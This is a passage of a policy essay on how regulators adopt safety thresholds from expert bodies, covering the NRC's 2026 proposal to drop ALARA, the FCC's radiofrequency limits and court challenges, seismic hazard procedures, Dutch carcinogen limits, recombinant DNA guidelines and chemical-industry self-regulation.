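At the same meeting, Bahadori proposed a compromise. His paper, *A Proposed Process to Define Optimization-Exempt Dose Values* (2025), describes a way to identify doses so low that operators would not have to consider reducing them further. ALARA would still apply to higher doses. He disclosed that he sat on the NCRP's council and had received NRC funding, so he had ties to both the experts and the regulator.

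Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, went much further that summer, arguing in a report for eliminating ALARA and raising the dose limits for workers and the public. The American Nuclear Society, a professional society for nuclear engineers and scientists, had convened an expert group that gave the opposite advice. The group wanted agencies to apply ALARA as its designers had intended. The society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* quotes the group's warning against "reigniting an esoteric scientific debate". The group also warned that any loss of the NRC's independence, real or perceived, would damage the industry's credibility. Many of the society's members would gain from a larger nuclear industry, so it had no obvious motive to defend costly rules.

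The Energy Department acted before the NRC, removing ALARA from its own rules by early 2026 (E&E News, *DOE kills decades-old radiation safety standard*). It did not need the NRC's agreement because the department's rules generally cover only its own staff, contractors and facilities, as Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* explains. As a result, the two agencies now applied different duties to people doing similar work.

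State regulators worried that the NRC would follow. In January 2026 their association, the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors (CRCPD, 2026), wrote to the commissioners that removing ALARA while reconsidering LNT could raise routine exposures and lead more people to exceed the limits. The association claimed no technical authority to judge LNT, and asked the NRC to base any change to the basic principles on the recommendations of the NCRP, a professional body.

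In March, Nieh said the agency was "not being pressured" by the White House to take specific action, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). It is hard to know how much weight to give that. The NRC's proposal opens by naming the executive order as the reason for the rule, and also cites energy demand from technologies such as artificial intelligence. But an agency that was merely following orders would probably have given the president more of what he asked for.

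### What the NRC kept and what it dropped

The proposed rule, released on 1 July 2026, keeps LNT and the dose limits of 5 rem for workers and 100 millirem for the public. The NRC gives reasons to doubt the model at very low doses, including cells' ability to repair damage, but concludes that no alternative has enough scientific support to be used in regulation. For the same reason, it rejects a fixed cutoff for a safe dose for cancer.

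Legal caution, like the science, supports keeping the LNT model. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that doing so should make the rule easier to defend in court. The commission had endorsed the model in 2021 and would have needed strong new evidence to justify abandoning it five years later.

ALARA was easier to give up because the NRC could present the change as administrative. The agency stands by its 2021 account of what ALARA is supposed to mean, but objects that operators and inspectors came to expect every available reduction, however small. As evidence, it points out that nuclear operators vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their figures are generally far above the value it recommends. The NRC considered issuing a clarification instead, but decided that this would not fix the problem permanently.

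In place of ALARA, operators would take specific actions at set doses. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives the agency's example: radiation training at an expected 100 millirem a year, individual monitoring at 500, and special procedures for anyone who will exceed 5 rem. Existing rules already require training at 100 millirem and monitoring at 500. For a worker expecting 2 rem a year, the main difference would be that the employer no longer had a general duty to look for reasonable ways to reduce that dose.

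The rule would also loosen several requirements:

| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's yearly limit | 5 rem | 5 rem, or up to 10 in one year if the five-year average stays below 5 |
| Duty below the limits | Reduce doses as far as is reasonable | Take set actions at set doses |
| Radioactive releases from a site | 10 millirem a year | 25, or a higher level below 100 that the operator justifies by cost |
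| Public limit | 100 millirem a year | 100, with higher limits case by case |

People caring for patients who have had radioactive treatments could also volunteer for higher doses. That exception has little to do with nuclear power, and it benefits the patient and family who accept the risk.

The NRC proposes to raise the level for releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Because it has kept the linear model, it can estimate the extra risk, and it puts the risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years at 9 in 10,000, up from 4 in 10,000. Someone who receives 25 millirem a year for 70 years accumulates 1.75 rem, and at about 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem, the risk comes to nearly 9 in 10,000. Few people would receive the maximum dose for that long. The upper end of the EPA's range for contaminated sites is 1 in 10,000, although the EPA assumes fewer years of exposure.

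The estimated savings are modest, at $9.53 million a year for industry, $704,000 for the NRC and $244,000 for the states. If the whole industry share went to the country's 90-odd power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. Bahadori called the sums quite small and thought they could disappear if workers who received or feared higher doses demanded more pay. Nieh expects the main gain to come from new, smaller reactors, whose designers need to know when they have done enough. That may be right, but the NRC's estimate doesn't show how large the gain would be.

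It is also unclear what would happen to doses. Nieh does not expect major changes at existing large reactors, according to the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). The NRC says that operators may keep their current programmes. If they all do, much of the saving will not appear. If they cut back on protective measures to save money, some workers will receive more radiation. The NRC can avoid that trade-off only to the extent that the savings come from paperwork.

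### The comments

The day after the rule appeared in the official register, the HPS asked for 15 more days to comment. Lewandowski (2026), *Health Physics Society Request for Extension of Comment Deadline*, explained that many federal and state programmes build on the NRC's rules, so the effects would reach well beyond the agency's own licensees. The comment period still closed on 31 August, as planned.

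Eleven state attorneys general opposed the rule in *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026). The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, urged the NRC in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) to start again or abandon the rule, and argued that better guidance on ALARA would have been enough. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Texas Public Radio that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to keep up the practices that had protected workers and the public. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), an advocacy group, considers even the present limits outdated and too weak.

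Other commenters thought the NRC had not gone far enough. America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) welcomed the end of ALARA and asked the agency to review LNT and the dose limits. Davin and Phalen's *Comments of the National Association of Manufacturers on NRC's Rulemaking* (2026) also backed the rule and asked the agency to go further. The association represents regulated companies, among others.

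Some supporters of nuclear power did not support the whole package. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, approved of keeping LNT but had concerns about other parts. The Alliance had argued in February that changes should rest on the best available science and a process that keeps public trust. ASTRO (2026), the society for doctors who treat cancer with radiation, supported graded actions and limited dose extensions but urged the NRC to maintain strong programmes based on ALARA.

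The sharpest disagreements were among people with the same training. Caffrey welcomed the end of ALARA. Bahadori approved of ALARA but agreed that people had consistently misinterpreted it. He found the NRC's response to the order broadly consistent with the science, but complained that the agency had left out key studies supporting LNT and that its remarks about the model being too cautious did not fully match the views of the ICRP and the NCRP.

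Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, values ALARA but supports the move to graded actions. However, she would require individual monitoring from 100 millirem instead of 500, and she does not see how the NRC can let workers exceed the annual limit without tracking their lifetime dose. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting more radiation, which would make it harder to call their consent voluntary. She suspects that some of the changes would replace one kind of subjectivity with another.

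Caffrey, Bahadori and Martinez all work at universities, so their disagreement cannot be a split by type of employer like the one surveys found among toxicologists. They accept much of the same evidence about low doses. They differ mainly over how much discretion practitioners should have and how much protection a worker needs where evidence is lacking.

The main bodies' positions don't divide neatly either:

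| | LNT | ALARA | Dose limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCRP | Keep | Keep, as optimisation | Keep 5 rem a year for workers, but lower the limit for the eye |
| Health Physics Society | Unreliable at low doses | Keep for public exposure | Adequate for workers |
| NRC proposal | Keep | Remove | Keep, with new exceptions |
| America First Policy Institute | Review | Replace | Review |

The executive order treated the ALARA rule as a consequence of the LNT model, so that doubts about LNT would undermine ALARA. The HPS supports ALARA despite doubting LNT, and the NRC has accepted LNT but not ALARA. Both positions are consistent, though neither follows from the science alone. Anyone who cannot exclude a small risk has a reason to take inexpensive precautions against it. A regulator can also accept that every dose carries some risk and still decide that operators need not spend more to reduce doses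 already below a certain level.

The NRC resisted the president's challenge to the scientific consensus but gave way on ALARA, a duty that depended on judgement, so it is misleading to describe the dispute as regulators against experts. Many experts would defend that distinction. But ALARA also gave the profession its greatest influence over the doses people received. Removing it would shift that influence to the NRC, which would write the list of required actions, and to the companies, which could stop once they had completed the list.

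The rule is not yet final. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 (American Nuclear Society, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but by September the NRC had scheduled the final version for 17 February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The NRC must respond to the significant comments before then.

It also faces a petition from a community panel that follows the clean-up at Three Mile Island, the site of the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant. According to a notice published by the Health Physics Society (2026), the panel alleges that the NRC never consulted the health physicists at the EPA, the Energy Department and the Defense Department, as the order required. The panel wants the NRC to halt the rule and review all federal radiation standards jointly with the other agencies. For ALARA, it proposes a simple lower cut-off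 with clear guidance, similar to the floor Bahadori suggested to the NRC a year before the proposal came out.

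## Who answers for a threshold borrowed from a professional body?

The NRC employs radiation specialists who can argue with the ICRP. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American radio, television and phone networks. It is not a health agency, but it limits how much radio energy a phone may deposit in a person's body. It took those limits from professional bodies in 1996. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had not properly explained why the limits were still adequate, and in October 2026 the agency was still collecting comments for its response to the ruling.

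Unlike X-rays, radio waves carry too little energy to strip electrons from atoms. Strong radio waves heat the body, and scientists can measure that heating well. The poorly measured part of the hazard is the possible "non-thermal" effects of weaker waves. Scientists disagree about whether these effects exist and whether they would be harmful.

### From overheated animals to a phone limit

The limits use the specific absorption rate, the power in watts that each kilogram of tissue absorbs (W/kg). In the experiments behind them, animals trained to work for food slowed down or stopped when they absorbed about 4 W/kg across the whole body, typically as their temperature rose by about 1°C. A resting adult produces roughly 1 W/kg of heat. Standard setters divided 4 W/kg by 10 to get a limit of 0.4 W/kg for workers, then divided that limit by 5 to get 0.08 W/kg for the public.

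The factor of 10 is a conventional margin. For the factor of 5, the NCRP compared a 40-hour working week with the 168 hours in a full week and rounded the result. That reasoning suits a hazard that accumulates, but the body sheds heat continuously, so a week of mild warming does not add up to a dangerous temperature. The factor of 5 makes more sense as a precaution for children, the sick and anyone else who did not choose the exposure.

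A phone mostly heats the tissue next to it, so it needs a second limit. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, reasoned that the hottest spots in an exposed body absorb about 20 times the average. It therefore multiplied the whole-body limit of 0.08 W/kg by 20 to get a local limit of 1.6 W/kg, averaged over any gram of tissue.

The FCC did exercise some judgement in 1996. It first proposed adopting the IEEE's standard, but health and environmental agencies preferred the NCRP's recommendations, and the final rule combined the two. Most European countries instead follow the guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent scientific body based in Germany.

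| | FCC | ICNIRP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body, public | 0.08 W/kg | 0.08 W/kg |
| Whole body, workers | 0.4 W/kg | 0.4 W/kg |
| Head and trunk, public | 1.6 W/kg over 1 gram | 2 W/kg over 10 grams |
| Head and trunk, workers | 8 W/kg over 1 gram | 10 W/kg over 10 grams |

The American phone limit is stricter than it looks because it averages absorption over one gram of tissue, while ICNIRP's limit averages over ten, which dilutes a hot spot. Suppose one gram absorbs 4 W/kg and the nine grams around it absorb 1.5 W/kg. The ten-gram average is 1.75 W/kg, which meets ICNIRP's limit, but the hottest gram absorbs two and a half times the FCC limit.

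Both sets of limits protect against heating. The whole-body limit for the public is a fiftieth of the level that disturbed the animals, which is a comfortable margin if heating is the only danger. If radio waves can also do harm without heating, nobody knows whether there is a margin or how large it is.

### What the court found unexplained

In its *Reassessment of Exposure to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields Limits and Policies* (2013), the FCC asked whether its limits needed updating. The IEEE had revised its standard since 1996, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified radio waves as possibly carcinogenic. In 2019 the FCC closed the inquiry without changing the limits, and campaign groups sued.

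The D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC, two to one, in *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). The challengers had cited studies reporting damage to sperm, memory and the nervous system at exposures below the limits. In response, the FCC relied on statements from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had reviewed all the evidence and found no support for harm. Judge Robert Wilkins accepted that the FCC could rely on the FDA's expertise. But the FDA had not explained why it discounted the studies, so the court had no reasoning to review. The FCC also argued that no other health agency had called for stricter limits. Wilkins replied that the agencies' silence did not show whether they had looked at the evidence.

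Several of the FCC's other conclusions failed for the same reason. The agency tests phones up to 2.5 centimetres from a mannequin's body, though many people carry them closer. It defended the gap by citing the large safety margin in its limits, which assumes no harm below them. It made the same assumption about children, long-term exposure and new technology. It also ignored a letter from the Interior Department about the effect of phone masts on migratory birds.

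The FCC won on cancer. A government study had found tumours in rodents exposed to phone radiation, and the FCC had explained that it did not apply the result to people because the animals received radiation over their whole bodies, for longer and at higher levels than people do. It also cited ICNIRP's detailed criticism of the study, so it was again relying on an outside body's judgement, but this time with the reasons given.

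The D.C. Circuit took no position on whether the limits are safe, and they stayed in force. It also did not decide whether critics must show that the limits are inadequate or the FCC must show that they are adequate, because it held that the challengers had not properly raised the question with the agency first. The benzene ruling had put the burden of proof on the regulator that wanted a stricter limit.

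Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in part, thought the majority had been far too demanding. Congress had made the FDA responsible for protecting people from electronic radiation, and the record ran to more than 10,500 pages. She examined the five research sources the majority had cited and found them tentative or unreliable. One review listed 31 studies that found no significant effect on human behaviour and 20 that found one, including at least four in which behaviour improved. These are good objections, and the majority conceded that such a discussion would probably have been enough if the FCC had written it. Henderson's took only a few pages, so the FCC could have met the court's demand without years of new research.

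Her claim that ICNIRP's limit is significantly higher than the FCC's was weaker. She compared ICNIRP's limit of 2 W/kg for the head and trunk with both the FCC's 1.6 W/kg limit and its whole-body limit of 0.08 W/kg, but ICNIRP's whole-body limit is the same as the FCC's.

### Five years without an answer

The court found that the FCC had failed to explain itself, but it set no deadline. Five years after the ruling, Children's Health Defense, one of the groups that had sued, asked the court to make the FCC comply within 90 days, according to The Defender's *Children’s Health Defense Seeks to Force FCC to Comply With 2021 Ruling*. The Defender quotes a director of the group as saying that the court had found the limits outdated and unsafe for children, which it had not. In late August 2026 the court gave the agency 30 days to respond to the petition, according to *THIRTY DAYS TO EXPLAIN THIRTY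 YEARS* by Senum, a campaigner.

On 17 September the FCC asked for comments on the issues the court had sent back (Mondaq, *Wireless Roundup (October 2026)*, 2026). It excluded the questions on which it had won, including cancer. Amateur radio operators must also obey the limits, and their association reported that the FCC promised to give particular weight to comments from people with health expertise (ARRL, *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure*, 2026). Later that month the agency argued that it needed more time (Dreid, *FCC Looking To Duck Mandamus In 2021 RF Exposure Order*, 2026). An environmental group then urged it to examine current science instead of relying on old conclusions (Cole, *FCC Urged To Consider New Cellphone Radiation Studies*, 2026).

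In January the FDA removed webpages containing "old conclusions" about phone radiation while its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), studied the subject, according to Powers Health's *HHS announces new study of cellphone radiation and health* (2026). One of the three FDA statements that the FCC had cited in 2019 was a webpage. A regulator that adopts another body's conclusion without the reasons has little to support its position if that body withdraws the conclusion. HHS (2026) opened a broader call for evidence on the same day that the FCC opened its own. The HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has linked phones to cancer and was one of the challengers' lawyers in the 2021 case, so critics may question the department's neutrality as campaigners question the FCC's.

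The FCC could still find support elsewhere. According to Fox News, the World Health Organization says that research has not causally linked wireless technology to any adverse health effect. But in a 2026 paper cited in a press release carried by North Texas e-News, Ronald Melnick and Joel Moskowitz argue from animal data that the limits fail to account for cancer and reproductive harm. The FCC would have to explain why it finds one body of evidence more convincing.

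Meanwhile the FCC has made masts easier to build. On 30 September it approved an order to narrow its environmental reviews, according to National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026). Under the older rules, exceeding the radio-frequency limits was one trigger for a closer review. The draft, the FCC's *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), would exempt many wireless projects from environmental review unless the antenna structure needed registration. Its summary mentions no change to the limits themselves. Local governments cannot make up for the narrower reviews, because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars them from refusing a mast over the effects of its emissions if it meets the FCC's limits.

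OSHA and the FCC both ended up with old limits because an existing limit stays in force while people dispute whether to change it. The result was the same although OSHA had to justify every limit it wanted to change and the FCC had to justify keeping the limits it had.

### When borrowing becomes delegation

The 2021 ruling concerned the quality of the FCC's reasoning. American constitutional law separately bars private bodies from making the final decision on rules that bind other people.

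In the leading case, Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with unions representing more than half of the miners, fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. Its main objection was that the law gave this power to private parties whose interests could conflict with those of the competitors they would bind. Congress then let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

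The Court applied the same test in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates how much the fund needs each quarter, and the FCC uses that estimate to set the phone companies' contribution rate. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the estimate counts as approved. The challengers called this a rubber stamp. Six justices upheld the scheme because the non-profit has to follow the FCC's policies and the FCC can revise the non-profit's figures. One of the six, Ketanji Brown Jackson, doubted that a separate rule against private delegation exists.

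A case about horse racing comes closer to safety thresholds. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national rules on doping and track safety, and the Federal Trade Commission had to approve any that were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022 because the commission could not change the rules on policy grounds, such as how strict they should be. Congress amended the law within weeks to give the commission that power.

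The FCC's limits easily satisfy this requirement, since the agency chose specific numbers in 1996 and can replace them. A statute requiring phone makers to follow whatever ICNIRP recommends in future would be much more vulnerable to challenge. But courts mainly ask whether the agency can overrule the experts, not whether it has thought about what they wrote, so an agency can pass the constitutional test even if it hardly uses that power for 30 years.

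### Making the professional body answer

Sometimes the professional body itself has to answer in court. ASME v. Hydrolevel, which reached the Supreme Court in 1982, began when a small company, Hydrolevel, started to win customers with a new low-water cutoff, a safety device that stops the fuel when a boiler runs short of water. Hydrolevel's model included a time delay. John James, a vice-president of the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code.

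James and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a delay met the code. An ASME employee passed the letter to the chairman, who himself wrote a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel eventually failed.

ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court still held it liable under competition law, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, which was why customers trusted the reply. The majority also reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse and that the threat of damages would make it do so.

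That threat protects competitors better than it protects the public. Hydrolevel could prove lost sales, but a worker who falls ill after exposure below a recommended limit may be unable to show that a stricter limit would have helped. Claims by injured people occasionally succeed. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a negligence verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which had declined to recommend an indirect screening test before a man caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. In other cases, courts have refused to hold standard setters responsible. Wider liability might make professional bodies more careful, but it might also lead volunteers to stop recommending limits for the hazards that are hardest to measure.

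### Europe treats borrowed standards as law

EU judges have brought harmonised standards under public control in a different way. Manufacturers that follow these standards are presumed to have met the legal requirements. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The contractor sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. A private organisation had written it, but the European Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference that gave it legal effect.

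If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it. Standards organisations usually sell their documents, and the Commission had refused to give two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the reasons for secrecy. One of the four standards covered nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that includes carcinogens, and without free access a parent would have had to buy it to find out how much of them a toy was allowed to release.

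Sales help to pay for writing standards, so a body that loses that income to free access may depend more on companies. Publication also covers only the finished text, and neither ruling requires anyone to publish the studies behind a limit or the committee's reasons for choosing it. Outsiders need both to judge a limit for a poorly measured hazard.

### How to borrow a number

A regulator that borrows a threshold should first state in its own words which harm the threshold is meant to prevent, how large the safety margin is and why the remaining risk is acceptable. For radio waves, the FCC should say that its limit is based on heating and explain why it considers that sufficient.

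The regulator should then answer any evidence that challenges an assumption on which the limit depends, though it need not answer every letter. A week before the 2021 ruling, the same court had approved the way another agency, the bureau that regulates alcohol labels, relied on the FDA. The bureau had consulted the FDA about a distiller's health claims, but it had also gone through each study, explained why it agreed with the FDA's reading and reached its own decision. An agency with few scientists can do the same if its advisers give reasons for their conclusion.

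The regulator should also set a date for review. The American National Standards Institute, which approved the IEEE standard that the FCC used, expects sponsors to reaffirm, revise or withdraw their standards about every five years. The FCC copied the numbers without that schedule. After a review, the agency may conclude that the old number is still the best available. But it must publish its decision by the set date, and a court must be able to enforce that deadline.

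## Which ways of sharing the work have succeeded?

OSHA and the FCC copied finished thresholds from outside experts and then struggled to revise or defend them. Other authorities ask experts only to measure the danger, let scientists write the first rules, or leave enforcement to an industry, with or without backing from a public authority. The weakest results came from a chemical industry programme in which nobody outside the companies had a veto.

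### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

Earthquakes strong enough to threaten a nuclear plant are so rare in the eastern United States that a few centuries of records contain little information about them. Two large studies in the 1980s relied on experts to estimate the hazard at nuclear sites there. The experts within each study disagreed, and the two studies' averages clearly differed, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. The NRC, the Energy Department and the electricity industry's research institute then sponsored a committee to work out how such studies should use experts. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published its procedure, now also known as SSHAC, in 1997.

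The organisation that needs the result, often the plant's owner, pays for the study. A technical team collects the available data and models, and in the more demanding versions it holds three workshops. The team identifies the data that matter at the first workshop and questions scientists who defend rival models at the second. It then builds its own model, weighting each defensible view, and presents a draft for criticism at the third. A separate panel reviews the work throughout and must sign a closing letter before the study is complete.

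Team members have to represent the range of views that the evidence can support, even if they favour one view. They must also leave out any model they consider indefensible, instead of including it with a tiny weight to please its supporters.

An owner may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking, and experts who know that limit may shift their estimates towards it. The guidelines therefore suggest presenting early results only as ratios to a base case, so that the experts can see which assumptions matter without seeing how strong the shaking would be.

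The result is a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking will exceed each level. For the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Assessment of Updated Seismic Hazard Information* (2023) gives a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that peak acceleration will exceed 0.267 g and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will exceed 0.529 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. Seismology alone cannot determine what level of shaking the plant should be built to withstand.

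The NRC made that choice in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007). It wants the yearly chance that important parts of a plant start to bend permanently to be about 1 in 100,000. Parts built to nuclear standards can usually take more than their design shaking before that happens, so the design level can be one that earthquakes exceed more often. The calculation starts with the 1-in-10,000 shaking and multiplies it by

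0.6 × (0.529 ÷ 0.267)^0.8 = 1.037,

or by 1 if the formula gives less than that. Vogtle's design level comes out at 0.277 g. If the rarer shaking were three times as strong as the commoner one, instead of twice, the factor would be 1.445 and the design level 0.386 g. If the NRC had simply told owners to design for the 1-in-100,000 shaking, the same expert curve would have given 0.529 g.

The NRC also decides what to do when the experts disagree. Suppose five equally weighted models put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 35 in 100,000. The median is 4 and the mean is 10. The 2007 method uses the mean, which a single credible model with a high estimate can raise considerably. The NRC's older method used medians, and its benchmark was the level of protection at 29 existing sites.

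In practice, experts also influenced the tolerable risk, because the NRC took its 1-in-100,000 target from an American Society of Civil Engineers standard. But the NRC adopted the target openly and for a stated purpose, and owners may propose a different method if they can justify it.

The procedure has made it fairly routine to revise hazard estimates. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC asked every operating American plant to recalculate its earthquake hazard, and its staff had assessed all the answers by December 2017. The staff have since applied a newer model of ground motion to the Vogtle plant. The estimated hazard rose for slow shaking, at around one cycle a second, and fell for shaking faster than five cycles a second. The staff concluded that the plant needed no further review. They could change the estimate without deciding again how much risk to accept. OSHA has never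 been able to do this for most of the chemicals it regulates.

According to the guidelines, no test can prove that a study has captured the proper range, so confidence in its estimates rests on the procedure and the reviewers. Even a careful panel can make the same mistake as the rest of its profession. The larger studies are also slow and expensive, and they do not guarantee the regulator's approval or end all argument. In Switzerland, the first big study, finished in 2004, gave such high and uncertain estimates that the plant owners paid for another.

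### Dutch limits for workplace carcinogens

The Dutch government sets tolerable risks in advance and applies them to every cancer-causing chemical for which scientists can find no safe level. *How are Occupational Exposure Limits determined?* describes the system in a guide from the Social and Economic Council (SER), through which employers and unions advise the government. The target is an extra risk of 4 in 100,000 after 40 years of exposure at work, or 1 in a million per year of exposure. No exposure limit may allow a risk above 4 in 1,000, which is 100 times the target.

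In the Netherlands, the minister for employment first asks the Health Council, an independent scientific body, what exposure corresponds to each level of risk. The council's *Guideline for the calculation of occupational cancer risk values* (2012) gives its experts one method for human studies and another for toxicological data. The experts publish their reasoning, and for some substances they take comments on a draft, as they did for *Hexavalent chromium compounds* (2016). The Social and Economic Council then asks employers, workers and safety specialists how close workplaces can get to the target. The minister sets the limit, and the authorities normally review it every four years.

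This is the Red Book's split between assessing and managing risk, with the two jobs in separate organisations. The regulator also doesn't have to argue again for each chemical about what counts as a significant risk, the question on which OSHA lost the benzene case. The highest risk the Dutch system permits is four times the 1 in 1,000 that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on, so the system is not especially strict.

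Silica dust shows how the system works and where it can fail. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that an expert assessment matched the target risk to an exposure of 0.0004 milligrams per cubic metre of air and the prohibited risk to 0.04, counting only deaths from lung cancer. Both the exposures and the risks differ by a factor of 100, so the experts assumed that risk is proportional to exposure. They still had to choose a dose-response curve, and the figures the minister receives depend on that choice.

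By the same straight-line estimate, OSHA's limit of 0.05 milligrams would allow about 5 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and ACGIH's value of 0.025 about 2.5. The Netherlands' own legal limit was well above 0.04 when the assessment came out, so Dutch law permitted more dust than the Dutch rule on risk would allow. The calculation revealed this discrepancy, but only the minister could lower the limit.

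Some critics also object that the Health Council considers only harm and the Social and Economic Council considers mainly cost. Neither has to consider that having a job is good for people's health, so this benefit can be left out of the decision.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. They had no dose-response curve and no accident record, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread. In a letter published in July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee and consider issuing guidelines. NIH appointed the committee that October.

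About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Journalists attended, and lawyers warned the scientists that they might be liable for accidents. The participants agreed to match precautions to their best guess of the danger. Physical containment would range from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most worrying experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

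NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Work with primate DNA needed stricter containment than work with DNA from other mammals, because any virus hidden in it seemed more likely to infect people. For the middle level of biological containment, researchers had to show that no more than about 1 in 100 million bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. The scientists set a threshold for bacterial survival because they could measure it, whereas nobody could measure how dangerous an escape would be.

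The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only laboratories that took NIH money. Companies followed them voluntarily, and Congress debated several bills to cover everyone but passed none. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval, NIH cut some of his federal funding.

People outside science had little say at first. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and the scientists who attended were deciding how much risk their own research should impose on others. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. The board let the work go ahead in 1977 with a few extra safeguards. By then, NIH's committee had added a political scientist. In 1978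 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it to 25 members and gave about a third of the seats to people from other fields, such as law, ethics and public health.

Meanwhile, specialists in infectious disease concluded at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, under the strictest containment, and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and several times afterwards. In 1982 it considered making them voluntary, but kept them compulsory for the laboratories it funded.

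No one has traced an illness to the recombinant organisms in those early experiments, which could mean that the precautions worked or that there was little to prevent. The speed of correction is easier to judge. NIH issued rules within two years of Berg's letter and began to relax them less than three years after that, while OSHA kept its first beryllium limit for 46 years.

It helped that NIH could amend its guidelines without the lengthy rulemaking that OSHA faces, and that scientists could test in a laboratory whether the main fear was justified. The researchers also wanted looser rules, so they had a strong reason to produce the evidence quickly. If the first guidelines had been too lenient, researchers would have had less reason to hurry, and NIH, whose job was to promote research as well as control it, might not have pressed them.

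### Responsible Care

The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care set their own targets, and nobody punished companies that missed them. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the programme in 1989, almost five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the public blamed the whole industry for its worst members, so even a careful company needed the others to improve.

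Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes contained no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much, and it could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so. Competition law made penalties risky, because members might use them against rivals, as in the Hydrolevel case.

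King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, then compared each plant's emissions with that estimate. Companies whose plants emitted more than expected were more likely to be members.

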